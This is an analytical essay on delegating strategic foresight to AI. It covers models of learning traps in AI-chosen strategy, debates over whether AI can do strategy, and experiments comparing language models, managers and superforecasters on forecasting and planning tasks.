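In the paper's example, two firms each produce 22.5, 30 or 45 units. The price is 100 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If both produce 22.5, each earns 1,013. A firm that switched to 30 while its rival stayed at 22.5 would earn 1,125. But the firms' agents start with profit forecasts of 837 for producing 22.5 and 778 for producing 30, so both choose 22.5. Each firm then earns more than forecast, so it keeps producing 22.5 and never discovers that its forecast for 30 was too low. Customers pay 55 instead of the 40 they would pay if both firms produced 30, although the firms never made an agreement or threatened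 each other.

### A better option that stays untried

A simpler case with one firm shows the trap. The firm earns 10 a year from option A. Option B is in the catalog, but the firm has never used it. The AI assigns a probability of 0.1 to B paying 15 a year. If B doesn't pay 15, it pays 5 in its trial year, and the firm returns to A. The discount factor is 0.85, so money a year from now counts for 85 percent as much as money today.

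If B is better, the firm gains 5 a year from then on, worth 5/(1 − 0.85) = 33.33 today. If B is worse, the firm loses 5 once. Trying B therefore has an expected gain of 0.1 × 33.33 = 3.33 and an expected loss of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the AI chooses A.

A then pays 10, as forecast. This result provides no information about B, so the probability stays at 0.1 and the AI chooses A again every year. If B would have paid 15, the firm gives up a third of what it could have earned, while its forecasting record remains perfect.

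| Probability that B pays 15 | Expected gain | Expected cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.33 | 4.50 | A |
| 0.13 | 4.33 | 4.35 | A, just barely |
| 0.20 | 6.67 | 4.00 | Try B |

Choosing A at 0.1 is reasonable, because if nine in ten such options are bad, a firm that tried them all would lose money on average. But a firm whose estimate of 0.1 is far too low behaves the same way as a firm whose estimate is right, and neither ever learns whether its estimate is correct.

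A more patient firm would try B, because at a discount factor of 0.9 the expected gain rises to 5, which exceeds the cost. A shorter planning horizon favors A. Even at a probability of 0.2, an AI that planned only five years ahead would stay with A, because the expected gain of 3.71 is less than the cost of 4. With a six-year horizon, the expected gain would be 4.15, and the AI would try B. Neshenko and Ryall show that, by the AI's own forecasts, limiting the horizon to *T* years can cost at most 2πδᵀ⁺¹/(1 − δ), where π is the largest profit possible in a year and δ is the discount factor. With π at 15, this limit is about 75 for five years and 1.3 for thirty.

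Managers could also reduce the loss from trying B. If a pilot project cut that loss from 5 to 3, the expected loss would fall to 2.7, and trying B would be worthwhile even at a probability of 0.1. Managers can arrange this without knowing more about B than the AI does, as long as they notice that nobody has tested it.

This example does not require an AI. Neshenko and Ryall cite Repenning and Sterman (2002), who showed how managers who learn only from the results of their own choices invest too little in improving their processes. Replacing a manager with an AI that has the same options and beliefs would not change the result.

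### An option that is not in the catalog

Option C is an option nobody has listed. Suppose the utility's system compares reservoirs, recycling plants and leak repair, but its catalog omits paying upstream farmers to leave fields unplanted in dry years. The AI assigns no probability to this arrangement and would not consider it until someone added it to the catalog, even with more patience, a longer horizon or a cheaper pilot.

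Neshenko and Ryall call this frame-expanding innovation. After someone adds an option, the AI extends its theories to cover it and starts learning again, and the market eventually settles into a new equilibrium. Adding C may not be enough, because whoever adds it also supplies its starting forecast. If they give C the same numbers as B, the firm will never try C either.

The argument for keeping people involved depends on the assumption that they can add options the AI lacks. Neshenko and Ryall attribute this ability to an "awareness of unawareness", which means sensing that one's picture of a problem is incomplete and searching for what is missing. They argue that AI lacks this awareness because it is weaker than people at skills such as causal reasoning, learning from a few examples and setting its own goals. The work they cite for these weaknesses dates from 2024 or earlier, and AI has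 improved greatly since. They call the assumption their most controversial and leave open whether the human advantage will last.

As they note, their mathematics requires only that the manager know about something that the AI does not, and a planner who talks to farmers may well meet that condition. The catalog's limits are also partly a matter of permission, because it contains the actions that a firm allows its software to propose. The firm could let the AI add entries, and if the additions were good, the firm would no longer depend on a person to escape the trap.

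### Why a profitable firm may leave the AI alone

Even a manager who could find a new option may decide not to look. Neshenko and Ryall consider a manager who can pay for one search for a cheaper way of doing business. The search is worthwhile only if

ηδᵈ(2ω − 1)s/(1 − δ) > K + φ + η(1 − δᵈ)V.

On the left, η is the chance that the search succeeds, *s* is the yearly saving, *d* is the number of years the market needs to settle again, and ω is the probability that it returns to its highly profitable state. On the right, *K* is the cost of the search, φ is the cost of disruption, and *V* is the value of carrying on as before. If ω is one-half or less, the search is never worthwhile.

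Suppose the firm earns 10 a year, so *V* is 66.67. The search and the disruption together cost 1, the chance of success is one-half, and success would save 3 a year. The market takes one year to settle, and the manager is 90 percent sure it will return to its comfortable state. The left side is then 6.8 and the right side is 6, so the manager searches. If the firm earned 20 a year instead, the right side would be 11 and the manager would leave the AI alone, even though the search would cost the same and could save the same amount.

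This result depends heavily on the formula's assumption that the firm earns nothing during the settling period, while the AI relearns the market. If the firm kept its usual income then, *V* would drop out of the inequality, and rich and poor firms would make the same decision. On the other hand, the paper describes the bad outcome as competition that wipes out nearly all profit, while the formula subtracts only an amount equal to the saving. A formula that matched the description would give profitable firms another reason to keep things as they are.

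The formula also treats η as fixed, though it might fall if managers lost their ability to find new options. In the example with a yearly profit of 10, searching pays only while η is above 0.28. If years of delegation pushed η below that, the firm would stop searching, which would be the right decision given its managers' reduced ability. The model could include the displacement claim by letting η fall with delegation, but Neshenko and Ryall don't do this.

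### What would count against the model

A theorem follows from its assumptions, so observations can only show that it doesn't describe real firms. For long-range planning, the most doubtful assumption is that the relationship between choices and outcomes never changes. The utility makes scenarios because the river may not behave as it used to. The theorem also assumes that agents learn from many rounds of decisions, but a utility might build one reservoir in fifty years.

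The theorem sets no date by which the market must settle, so a defender could answer any counterexample by saying that the market needs more time. A fair test would have to fix a period in advance. Researchers could follow firms that let an AI choose their strategy from a fixed catalog. If those firms' forecasts became accurate and they still adopted untried business models at a steady rate, the model would be wrong about them.

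Firms that stop trying new business models may already have found the best ones, so stopping would not by itself show that they had lost anything. Researchers could test this by having randomly chosen firms try options that their AI ranks low. If these options almost never did better, being locked in would do firms little harm. Neshenko and Ryall also predict that firms with cheap capital, such as utilities and state-backed companies, will produce more than their share of new business models, because they can wait longer for the benefits. If these firms produced less than their share, that would count against this part of the theory.

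### One system deciding for everyone

Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022), in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, raise a similar concern using organizational learning theory. They argue that an organization's learning is rich because its people develop different ways of acting, engage with their surroundings and reason about their goals. Replacing their decisions with machine learning could make the organization's routines less varied and reduce the causal, contextual and general knowledge that people gain from carrying them out. These losses would worsen the myopia of learning, the tendency to favor whatever has worked recently and in familiar settings.

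In the example of options A and B, a company can learn from disagreement among its managers, and relying on a single AI removes that disagreement. Suppose nine of ten regional managers think B has a 9 percent chance of being better, and the tenth thinks it has a 20 percent chance. The tenth manager tries B, and if it pays 15, the other nine hear about it and switch. A single AI that serves all ten regions and puts the chance at 10 percent never tries B, although its estimate is almost exactly the managers' average.

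The company could fix this problem fairly easily by setting the system to try unlikely options in one region out of ten. The company would learn more from that than from ten managers who copied one another. The loss of knowledge is harder to fix. A manager who places her region's orders finds out that sales fell because a bridge closed. Software that predicts the fall from sales data may order the right amount without anyone learning about the bridge. This argument applies less directly to language models, which can give reasons along with a recommendation, although people may not remember reasons they have only read.

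A company could test the theory by introducing such a system in randomly chosen regions. If those regions kept as many different ways of working as the others, and their staff could explain changes in sales as well as staff elsewhere, Balasubramanian and colleagues would be wrong about that company.

### Time pressure and accountability

Balasubramanian also worked with Lindebaum and colleagues on a theory about individual managers, *A Process Model of Managerial Phronesis in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), which examines phronesis, or practical wisdom. The University of Bath's summary of their argument, *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026), describes managers as developing this wisdom through real-world experience, reflection and contact with people.

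The harmful process in this theory is "epistemic de-skilling", which it predicts mainly under intense time pressure. A hurried manager uses the AI as a shortcut and stops asking questions or seeking other people's views. Over time the manager understands less about the staff, the customers and the moral side of decisions. The theory covers both losing such abilities and failing to develop them, so it predicts harm to the utility's recruit as well as its director.

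They expect the opposite process, "epistemic up-skilling", when managers know that they will have to justify their decisions. AI systems often explain their answers poorly. If the utility's director knows that the board will ask why a recycling plant is better than a larger reservoir, he has to fill the gaps in the explanation himself, which exercises his judgment.

This second process may be fragile because it depends on the AI giving poor explanations. If a model gives a fluent explanation, the director can repeat it to the board without having thought about it, and better models will make this easier. Many managers also face a deadline and a demanding board at the same time, and these pressures would have opposite effects.

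To test the theory, researchers would need to randomly assign managers who all use AI to tight or generous deadlines, and to having to justify their decisions or not. Some months later, all the managers would work on a new problem without AI. It would count against the de-skilling part of the theory if the hurried managers did as well as the others, and against the up-skilling part if those who had to justify their decisions did no better. The test would also need hurried managers who never used AI, because rushing may itself hinder learning. Existing experiments on accountability mostly measure how closely people check a system, not how well they later work without it.

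### Delegation without authority

Neshenko and Ryall's paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*. The editors' introduction, *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), separates the reasoning that a task requires from the freedom that an organization gives an AI to perform it. They rank reasoning on four levels:

1. Extending a trend.
2. Predicting the effect of a familiar action.
3. Predicting the effect of an action the firm has never taken.
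4. Building a new causal account of how to reach a future that nobody has seen.

Freedom also has four levels, from an analyst who gathers information to a chief executive who commits the company. The editors expect AI to gain freedom first where people can measure its performance, even if the reasoning is shallow. Organizations will delegate more when feedback is frequent, mistakes are reversible, the goal is clear and someone can be held accountable for the result. This prediction would be wrong if companies generally let AI decide on mergers before letting it adjust prices.

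Long-range planning meets few of these conditions. The utility will not know until 2045 whether its plan worked, and it cannot easily undo a reservoir. The editors' reasoning implies that the utility should be slow to let an AI decide. But they place drafting scenarios at the second-lowest level of freedom, because people still choose what to do. The utility could therefore delegate all the writing, which may be the part that builds judgment, without giving up any formal authority.

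Formal authority may also be a poor guide to who is in charge. In *AI as Strategist*, Gans compares AI and human strategists in a mathematical model based on Van den Steen's theory of strategy. He assumes that AI is strongest where data are plentiful and less credible where a decision depends on judgment. He finds that an AI needs the least formal authority where its analysis is best, presumably because people who trust its advice follow it without orders. His theory would be wrong if employees were no more willing to follow an AI on questions with plenty of data than on questions of judgment.

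Cristofaro and colleagues (2026) use "quasi-agency" to mean an AI's capacity to influence, without formal authority, how people frame a decision, what evidence they see, what they prioritize and what the organization remembers. Traditional theories of delegation focus on what employees do when their boss can't observe them. Here the risk comes more from changes to knowledge that nobody can trace. For example, the utility's board might vote freely on a list of projects that an AI had ranked. This concern would be exaggerated if people who received evidence prepared by an AI could say what the AI had left out, and set the same priorities as people who gathered their own evidence.

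### The dispute over whether AI can do strategy

The special issue also contains a debate with the same title, *Can AI Do Strategy?* by Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026). Felipe Csaszar answers yes, provided that scholars make strategy verifiable. A chess program can learn from wins and losses, but strategy has no such clear score, so he proposes benchmarks such as predicting how stock prices will react to companies' announcements. He defines strategy as choosing present actions that create superior future value, so in his view an AI need not reason as people do. He expects systems in which one agent proposes a plan, another attacks it, and others simulate competitors and customers. He predicts that people with AI will outperform people without it on strategic tasks with verifiable outcomes. Repeated failure to do so in fair contests would refute this prediction.

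Teppo Felin answers no. He sees strategy as forming a causal theory about the future, often one that most people reject. He argues that AI generalizes across many past cases and recombines patterns from its training data. He says a language model trained on all the scientific text available in 1633 would have labeled Galileo's sun-centered theory wrong. He also cites language models that Göttlich and colleagues (2025) trained only on text from before set dates, such as 1913, and argues that such models reproduce the dominant beliefs of their time.

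The thought experiment doesn't distinguish machines from people, because most scholars in 1633 would also have called Galileo wrong. Csaszar similarly replies that humans, too, can learn only from past experience. Felin considers the models' limit part of how the technology works, but researchers could test that by giving a model a business problem from just after its training cutoff. If the model repeatedly proposed strategies that nobody had published by then, and those strategies later succeeded in practice, Felin would be wrong.

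Karim Lakhani objects that critics compare AI with an ideal strategist, when real executives rarely use formal causal reasoning and experts make many mistakes. He cites research in which experienced dentists missed about half of the disease they were looking for. He thinks the comparison should be between a person working with AI and a similar person working alone, and that the evidence so far favors using AI on suitable tasks. Tests of how well models and people pick promising ventures are directly relevant to his argument.

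Other contributors expect people to keep part of the work. Mari Sako argues that strategy begins with deciding what the problem is, as when the utility chose to ask about supply instead of the reservoir. Her argument would be much weaker if AI systems chose problems that later proved as valuable to solve as the ones people chose. Jessica Hullman argues that unless people understand the assumptions an AI makes at each step, they have no reason to expect its strategy to fit their goals. Evidence that unsupervised plans fit an organization's goals as well as supervised ones would weaken her argument. Aaron Chatterji, who was OpenAI's chief economist when the essays appeared, expects AI to complement strategists, partly because a human has to be accountable for the result. His forecast would be wrong if companies used AI to replace their strategists.

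James Evans is more concerned with how AI presents its advice. He argues that commercial systems consider several views internally and then give the user one polished recommendation, which people tend to accept too easily. He wants these systems to show the disagreement, much as the utility's planners could ask a model for objections to their own scenarios. There would be little reason to show it if people decided just as well after receiving a single recommendation.

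As Sako observes, much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of strategy. Csaszar could be right if strategy means choosing actions that work, which an AI might do without ever forming a causal theory, while Felin could be right if strategy means forming such theories, even if AI makes the better choices. The debate is about the quality of the strategy, not the planners' own skill.

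Lakhani proposes tournaments in which people without AI, people with AI, and eventually AI agents alone would work on the same strategic challenges, to see who produces the best plans. The tournaments would also test people's own skill if they included teams that had used AI for several rounds and then competed without it.

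## Experiments with language models on forecasting and strategy tasks

Language models now do parts of foresight work as well as experts, so an organization gives something up by keeping that work in human hands. Tests of models working alone show roughly how much. In other experiments, people and models work together, which is closer to what organizations do.

### Predicting which ventures would raise money

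In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked language models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays for products before they exist. The forecasters made their predictions between October 31 and November 2, 2025, while the projects were still raising money. Every project had started after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorized the result. The researchers deposited all the predictions in a public archive before anyone knew the outcome.

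Models and people read the same project summaries of about 500 words each, which left out the product's name and the money raised so far. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. It wrote a short analysis each time before choosing a winner, and the number of wins determined its ranking. The researchers recruited 346 managers online, had each make three comparisons, and pooled the results into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without software.

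The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

where *d* is the distance between a project's predicted and actual place and *n* is 30. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. Turning the formula around gives the typical miss in places (as a root mean square), which is easier to picture.

| Forecaster | ρ | Typical miss | Pairs in the right order |
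|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 6 places | 79% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 9 places | 67% |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 11 places | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 12 places | about 52% |

Most of the GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71. The gap between Gemini and the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001), but the gap between Gemini and the best investor just misses the usual standard for significance (p = 0.063), because the sample was only 30 projects. The table also compares the best of about twenty models with the best of three investors, both picked in hindsight, whereas a company has to choose its model beforehand. When the researchers repeated the test on 26 other projects, without human participants, the models scored somewhat lower, and their ranking correlated only moderately with the first one (about 0.54).

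The managers did much better at picking the projects that would raise the most money, which is closer to what an investor cares about. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and most of the money went to a few of them. The managers' top five picks raised 85 percent as much as the five most successful projects, compared with 50 percent for the best investor's picks. Several models exceeded 83 percent. A group can therefore rank most options almost at random and still identify the ones that matter. For a planner looking for the few events that could wreck a plan, that may be more useful than ranking every option accurately.

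Csaszar and colleagues also averaged Gemini's ranking with the best investor's, which gave a result of 0.67, worse than Gemini alone. They warn that a person who adjusts a stronger model's answers may just add errors. But the investor never saw the model's analysis or argued with it. The result is evidence against averaging a planner's judgment with a model's, but it provides little evidence about a planner who drafts first and then asks the model for objections.

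Forecasting Kickstarter campaigns also suits models in ways that long-range planning does not. The public decides the outcome within weeks, the project summaries have a standard format, and the forecaster cannot influence the outcome. A water utility can influence demand through the rates it sets, and it will wait decades to learn whether its forecast was right.

### Level with the best human forecasters

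Forecasting tournaments cover a wider range of subjects. ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who earned that name by being unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. It uses the Brier score,

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ(*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²,

where *p* is the probability a forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains the published index, on which these two forecasters would get 100 and 50. (His examples fit the formula 100 × (1 − √*B*).) When he wrote in October 2026, superforecasters stood at 68.9, the best specialized AI system at 68.8, ordinary people at 62.8 and general models without special tuning at just over 61.

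The change came faster than the test's organizers had projected. An earlier update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points and projected parity for November 2026. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported several systems that could not be statistically distinguished from superforecasters. The leading system, Cassi AI's, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is irrelevant or outdated. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and settles on a number.

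Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, points out that the human scores date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. They normally discuss questions in teams, which improves accuracy. The company also suspects some systems of copying market prices. Part of ForecastBench uses questions from prediction markets and similar sites and shows forecasters the current price, which is the crowd's estimate. Answers from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a 0.994 correlation with those prices.

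In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether forecasters improve on the market price they are shown. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 11. On the market questions, 442 of them did worse than the market price, and none, including the superforecasters, reliably beat it after Dominus adjusted for the number of tests. The objection that AI models copy the price therefore weakens the claim that they show independent judgment on these questions, but it also weakens the same claim about humans.

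A separate tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the old baseline by giving professionals and AI systems the same current questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI systems trailed a team of ten professionals by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. Good Judgment wrote in July that the Metaculus professionals had led all the quarterly contests "by a large margin", but their lead was no longer large by the spring.

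Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reverses that view and notes that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in another Metaculus contest that August. He used to think that a feel for how things tend to go mattered more than full analysis. He now argues that human forecasters often rely on that feel because they lack time for the full analysis, and that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour.

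The tournaments are also better evidence than most earlier claims that AI had caught up. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives a reason to doubt claims based on questions whose answers were already known: the answers can leak into the material a model reads.

Few organizations employ superforecasters, so ordinary people are the fairer comparison for a planning team. Ordinary forecasters' score of 62.8 converts to a Brier score of about 0.138, and the best system's 68.8 converts to about 0.097, so ordinary forecasters' squared errors are roughly 40 percent larger. A utility that refused all AI help on questions like next year's interest rates would give up meaningful accuracy.

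### From checkable questions to scenarios

The utility's planners mostly need answers to other kinds of questions, such as the conditional question of whether upstream farmers would sell their water rights if the river shrank by a quarter. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found the models of the time significantly weaker on them than on ordinary questions. Experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

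Even a good conditional forecast may not be enough for planners to decide what to do. Suppose a model correctly predicts that water use will fall if the utility raises its rates. Utilities may tend to raise rates during droughts, when people are watering their lawns less anyway, so the forecast could be right even if the higher rates have no effect. The planners need a causal forecast, a prediction of what would happen if they changed only the rates. Nobody can rerun a decade with different rates to check such a forecast, so the institute's researchers are using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

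Scenarios are even harder to score. *Squeeze*, the utility's scenario with the worst shortage, would not be a failure if the shortage never came, so researchers have to ask people what they think of a scenario instead. For *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a language model wrote 8,356 short scenarios about what could go wrong when AI agents do people's jobs. Forty-five workers in those jobs rated 450 of the scenarios on five-point scales, giving them 4.03 for plausibility and 3.70 for usefulness, but only 2.96 for originality. A second language model rated the full set 4.81 for plausibility and 1.80 for originality.

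Those ratings suggest that the model can write competently about familiar risks. Shell's first company-wide scenarios were also plausible, but managers could not use them. The ratings cover only the model's work, so they do not show that people would have been more original. They also cannot show whether a scenario would change anyone's mind, which Wack came to care about.

Some organizations would have no scenarios at all without a model. *Polyscene* (2026), which describes a system for generating scenarios, notes that structured scenario planning is largely limited to organizations with dedicated foresight teams, and that smaller organizations and public bodies do it infrequently. If a town has never run a scenario exercise, using a model to write scenarios cannot erode its skill at writing them.

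### Product ideas with and without ChatGPT

*Generative artificial intelligence for managerial foresight* (Cristofaro, Augier and Leoni, 2026) reports an experiment that varied both the foresight exercise and the amount of AI, which brings it especially close to the question of delegated foresight among experiments on people working with a model. The 252 participants, all professionals who make decisions about new products, each had 90 minutes to suggest extensions of a start-up's vacuum cleaner, such as attachments for other parts of the home.

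The researchers assigned them at random to four groups. One group began working on ideas immediately. The other three first imagined the company's next ten years, considering its resources and possible changes in technology, the economy and politics. Two of these three groups could use ChatGPT, but only for that exercise. Moderate use meant 5 to 15 exchanges, and heavy use meant at least 16. Three judges then rated each idea from 1 to 3 for business potential, difference from competitors and feasibility, giving a total between 3 and 9.

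| Group (63 people each) | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No foresight exercise, no AI | 5.10 | 1.35 |
| Foresight exercise, no AI | 6.25 | 1.20 |
| Foresight exercise, moderate ChatGPT use | 7.20 | 1.25 |
| Foresight exercise, heavy ChatGPT use | 5.35 | 1.32 |

An exercise in thinking about the future raised the score by 1.15 points when done without ChatGPT. Moderate use of ChatGPT added another 0.95 points, while heavy use removed most of the exercise's benefit. Judging by the reported averages and standard deviations, each ChatGPT group is about four standard errors from the group that did the exercise without it, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

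It is less clear what the heavy users did wrong. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of delegation, because a person who asks once for a complete account of the company's future has delegated more than one who spends twenty exchanges challenging ChatGPT's assumptions. The heavy users also had to reach 16 exchanges whether or not they had anything left to ask, so they may have been tired or distracted rather than dependent. The researchers and two outside academics set the boundary by looking at plots from a pilot with 16 doctoral students and two junior lecturers and judging where the pattern changed.

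Cristofaro and colleagues attribute the results to cognitive engagement, the mental effort people put into the task, which they measured in minutes. Moderate users spent 61 minutes on average, heavy users 45, and people without AI 34. On this account, moderate use of ChatGPT makes people think longer, which improves their ideas. But heavy users scored lower than people without AI despite spending eleven minutes more, so time cannot be the whole explanation. Minutes are also a rough measure of mental effort because they include time spent waiting for ChatGPT to finish writing.

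The article reports the statistics behind this explanation inconsistently. In the text, a coefficient of 1.25 is the effect of the foresight exercise on engagement, but in the table it is the effect of AI use. The text gives −0.45 and −0.35 as the indirect effects for heavy use and no use, but the table lists them as the curved parts of other relationships. The table of group results pairs an F-value of 8.22 with a p-value of 0.451, which cannot both be right for groups of this size. The four averages may well be sound, but the analysis of why they differ needs correcting before anyone relies on it.

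The design also has gaps. No group used ChatGPT without the foresight exercise, so the study cannot show whether ChatGPT helps foresight in particular. The groups with AI answered online, while the others answered on paper. The experiment used the ChatGPT of September 2023, which was much weaker than today's, and measured the quality of product ideas rather than of scenarios or long-range plans. No participant did a second task without ChatGPT, so the drop from 6.25 to 5.35 was in assisted performance and may not have lasted.

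How people use a model may matter more than how often they use it. Csaszar and colleagues describe an experiment by Camuffo and colleagues (2026) in which the design of the AI system affected whether users evaluated its output critically or delegated passively. A "copilot" that guided people through the task had different effects from a general chatbot. Csaszar and colleagues also cite Kanis and colleagues (2026), who found that using a language model can substantially change how broadly and deeply people picture a strategic problem without necessarily making their predictions more accurate, particularly when time is short.

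### Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price

In *Research*, a *Harvard Business Review* article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) describe an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. Çelebi (2025) gives the details in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. Participants saw a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and privately forecast the price one month ahead. Half of them then discussed the stock in small groups, while the rest consulted ChatGPT and could not talk to anyone. Everyone then revised their forecasts.

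The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while the people who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, while discussion had made the other group's forecasts more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

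The finding about accuracy is much weaker than a sample of 300 suggests, because every participant forecast the share price of the same company, Nvidia. Suppose both groups had started with an average forecast of $150. The ChatGPT group would have moved to $155.11 and the discussion group to $147.80. The discussion group's average would then have been closer to any final price below the midpoint of about $151.46, and the ChatGPT group's closer to any price above it. One piece of good news about Nvidia could have reversed the finding. Adding another 300 executives would not help, because their forecasts would be judged against the same price. A convincing test would need many companies, including some whose share prices had been falling, over many months.

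The experiment is better evidence of how the advice changed people's expectations. The two groups had similar expectations at first, which then moved in opposite directions. But no group worked alone without ChatGPT, so part of the difference could come from missing a conversation with other people. The version of ChatGPT used also lacked current market data, which today's forecasting systems routinely look up.

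In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank how they would perform the following week. Across 1,283 contests, the model gave too much weight to recent gains, which tended to reverse, so the stocks it ranked higher tended to do slightly worse. In a separate test it was too optimistic, predicting average monthly returns of 2.0 percent when the actual average was 1.12 percent. Warning it about the bias did not remove it, and the most effective prompt reduced it by only about 30 percent.

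This error matters to planners, and Shell's planning system also made it in the late 1960s. But GPT-4o is several generations old, and a model that shows a bias when reading columns of returns may not show it when writing about rivers or voters. The result is a reason for planners to test their own model on past turning points, with the dates and names removed.

### The consultants of 2023

The best-known experiment on AI and professional work is now mainly of historical interest. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports on 758 Boston Consulting Group staff who worked either with the April 2023 version of GPT-4 or without AI. About half of them developed an idea for a new shoe in 18 tasks, such as proposing products and dividing the market into segments. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more tasks and worked about a quarter faster, and graders rated their answers about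 32 percent higher. The weaker half of the consultants gained more than the stronger half.

The other half had to identify which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. The researchers designed the case so that the spreadsheet alone led to the wrong brand and the right answer depended on details in the interviews. Consultants without AI chose correctly 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.6 percent for those with GPT-4 and 60 percent for those who had also received instruction in prompting. The researchers called the uneven boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier", because the tasks looked about equally difficult to the consultants.

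The percentages come from an outdated model and a case designed around its weaknesses. The Kickstarter contest is now better evidence of how well AI handles strategic choices, because it used newer models and outcomes that nobody knew in advance. Neither study shows where the frontier of AI's abilities is today.

Graders rated the coherence of the brand recommendations at 5.86 out of 10 without AI, 6.90 with GPT-4 and 7.33 with GPT-4 and instruction. Both GPT-4 groups were wrong more often than the group without AI, but their reports were more persuasive. A board that reads only the final report could easily prefer the worse advice, and better writing by newer models will not make the mistake easier to notice.

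The early trials of AI-assisted forecasting are also out of date. In late 2024, AI systems trailed Metaculus professionals by about 9 to 11 points per question, so these trials tested whether a weaker adviser could still be useful. The best systems now match professionals, which raises the harder question of what a person adds.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (July 2026) reports a small experiment that divided 78 students and other adults in Berkeley into 26 teams of three, 14 of which could use one of four language models. Participants first took tests of reasoning, curiosity, intellectual humility and other traits. These traits predicted how well people forecast with AI, but the models' benchmark scores did not. With 14 AI teams spread over four models, the experiment could easily miss a difference between models. If the result holds,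 though, organizations that let their planners' abilities decline would also get less out of the AI.

Better forecasts do not guarantee better decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study of a bakery that used AI to predict the next day's sales. The forecasts became more accurate and the bakery threw away less, but it also sold less.

### When everyone consults the same model

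The same survey of earlier work cites Fügener and colleagues, who found that AI advice can make individuals more accurate while harming the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of a group's average to beat most of its members. This tendency depends on people making different mistakes, which partly cancel out, and advice from a shared source makes their mistakes more alike.

Suppose each of *n* planners estimates demand in 2045, with errors of variance σ² and a correlation *r* between any two planners' errors. The variance of their average is

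σ²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

For ten planners who think fairly independently, with *r* at 0.1, the variance of their average estimate is 0.19σ². If they all consult the same model, and it reduces each planner's error variance by 30 percent but raises the correlation to 0.5, the variance of the average becomes 0.7 × 0.55σ², or about 0.39σ². That is about twice the original variance, even though every planner has improved. These numbers are invented. At a correlation of 0.5, the model would have to cut each planner's error variance by about two-thirds for the team to break even, and by more than that for the team to benefit.

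Scanning for signals depends even more on variety, because the team needs only one person to notice something. If ten people search independently and each has a 10 percent chance of spotting an odd item, such as a court case over fish, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If they all read one model's summary instead, and the model is twice as likely to include the item as any one person is to spot it, the chance is 20 percent, and nobody on the team would know that the search had narrowed.

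Several results suggest that models resemble one another. In the Kickstarter contest, the rankings from most GPT-5 versions correlated with each other between 0.80 and 0.97, while the three investors agreed only modestly. Models from different companies can also be alike. When Chen and colleagues asked for forecasts of the American stock market, GPT-4o's correlated 0.74 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 0.67 with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Some of this agreement is harmless, since forecasters who are all right will also agree. The investors' disagreement did them little good, because one of them ranked the projects almost at random. Agreement is a problem when the models share an error, as they did when they extrapolated from recent stock returns.

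These studies measured correlations between models' answers. None compared scenarios that people wrote with and without a model, so it is still an inference that AI help makes organizations' scenarios more alike. The inference is reasonable for the highest degree of delegation. If forty utilities upload similar flow records and ask the same model for four futures, they will probably get similar ones, and all forty may be unprepared for the same surprise. People also converge without AI, and *Polyscene* notes that scenario workshops can suffer from tunnel vision.

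Organizations like the utility could have each planner write down signals and critical uncertainties before anyone opens the model, which takes little effort and keeps their first ideas independent. They could also explicitly ask for variety. *Polyscene* describes a system designed to produce diverse scenarios. The system follows possible combinations of events and writes a scenario for each one it can reach within its budget. It might well cover more possibilities than ten tired people in a meeting, as long as somebody adds the events missing from its starting list.

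### After the tool is gone

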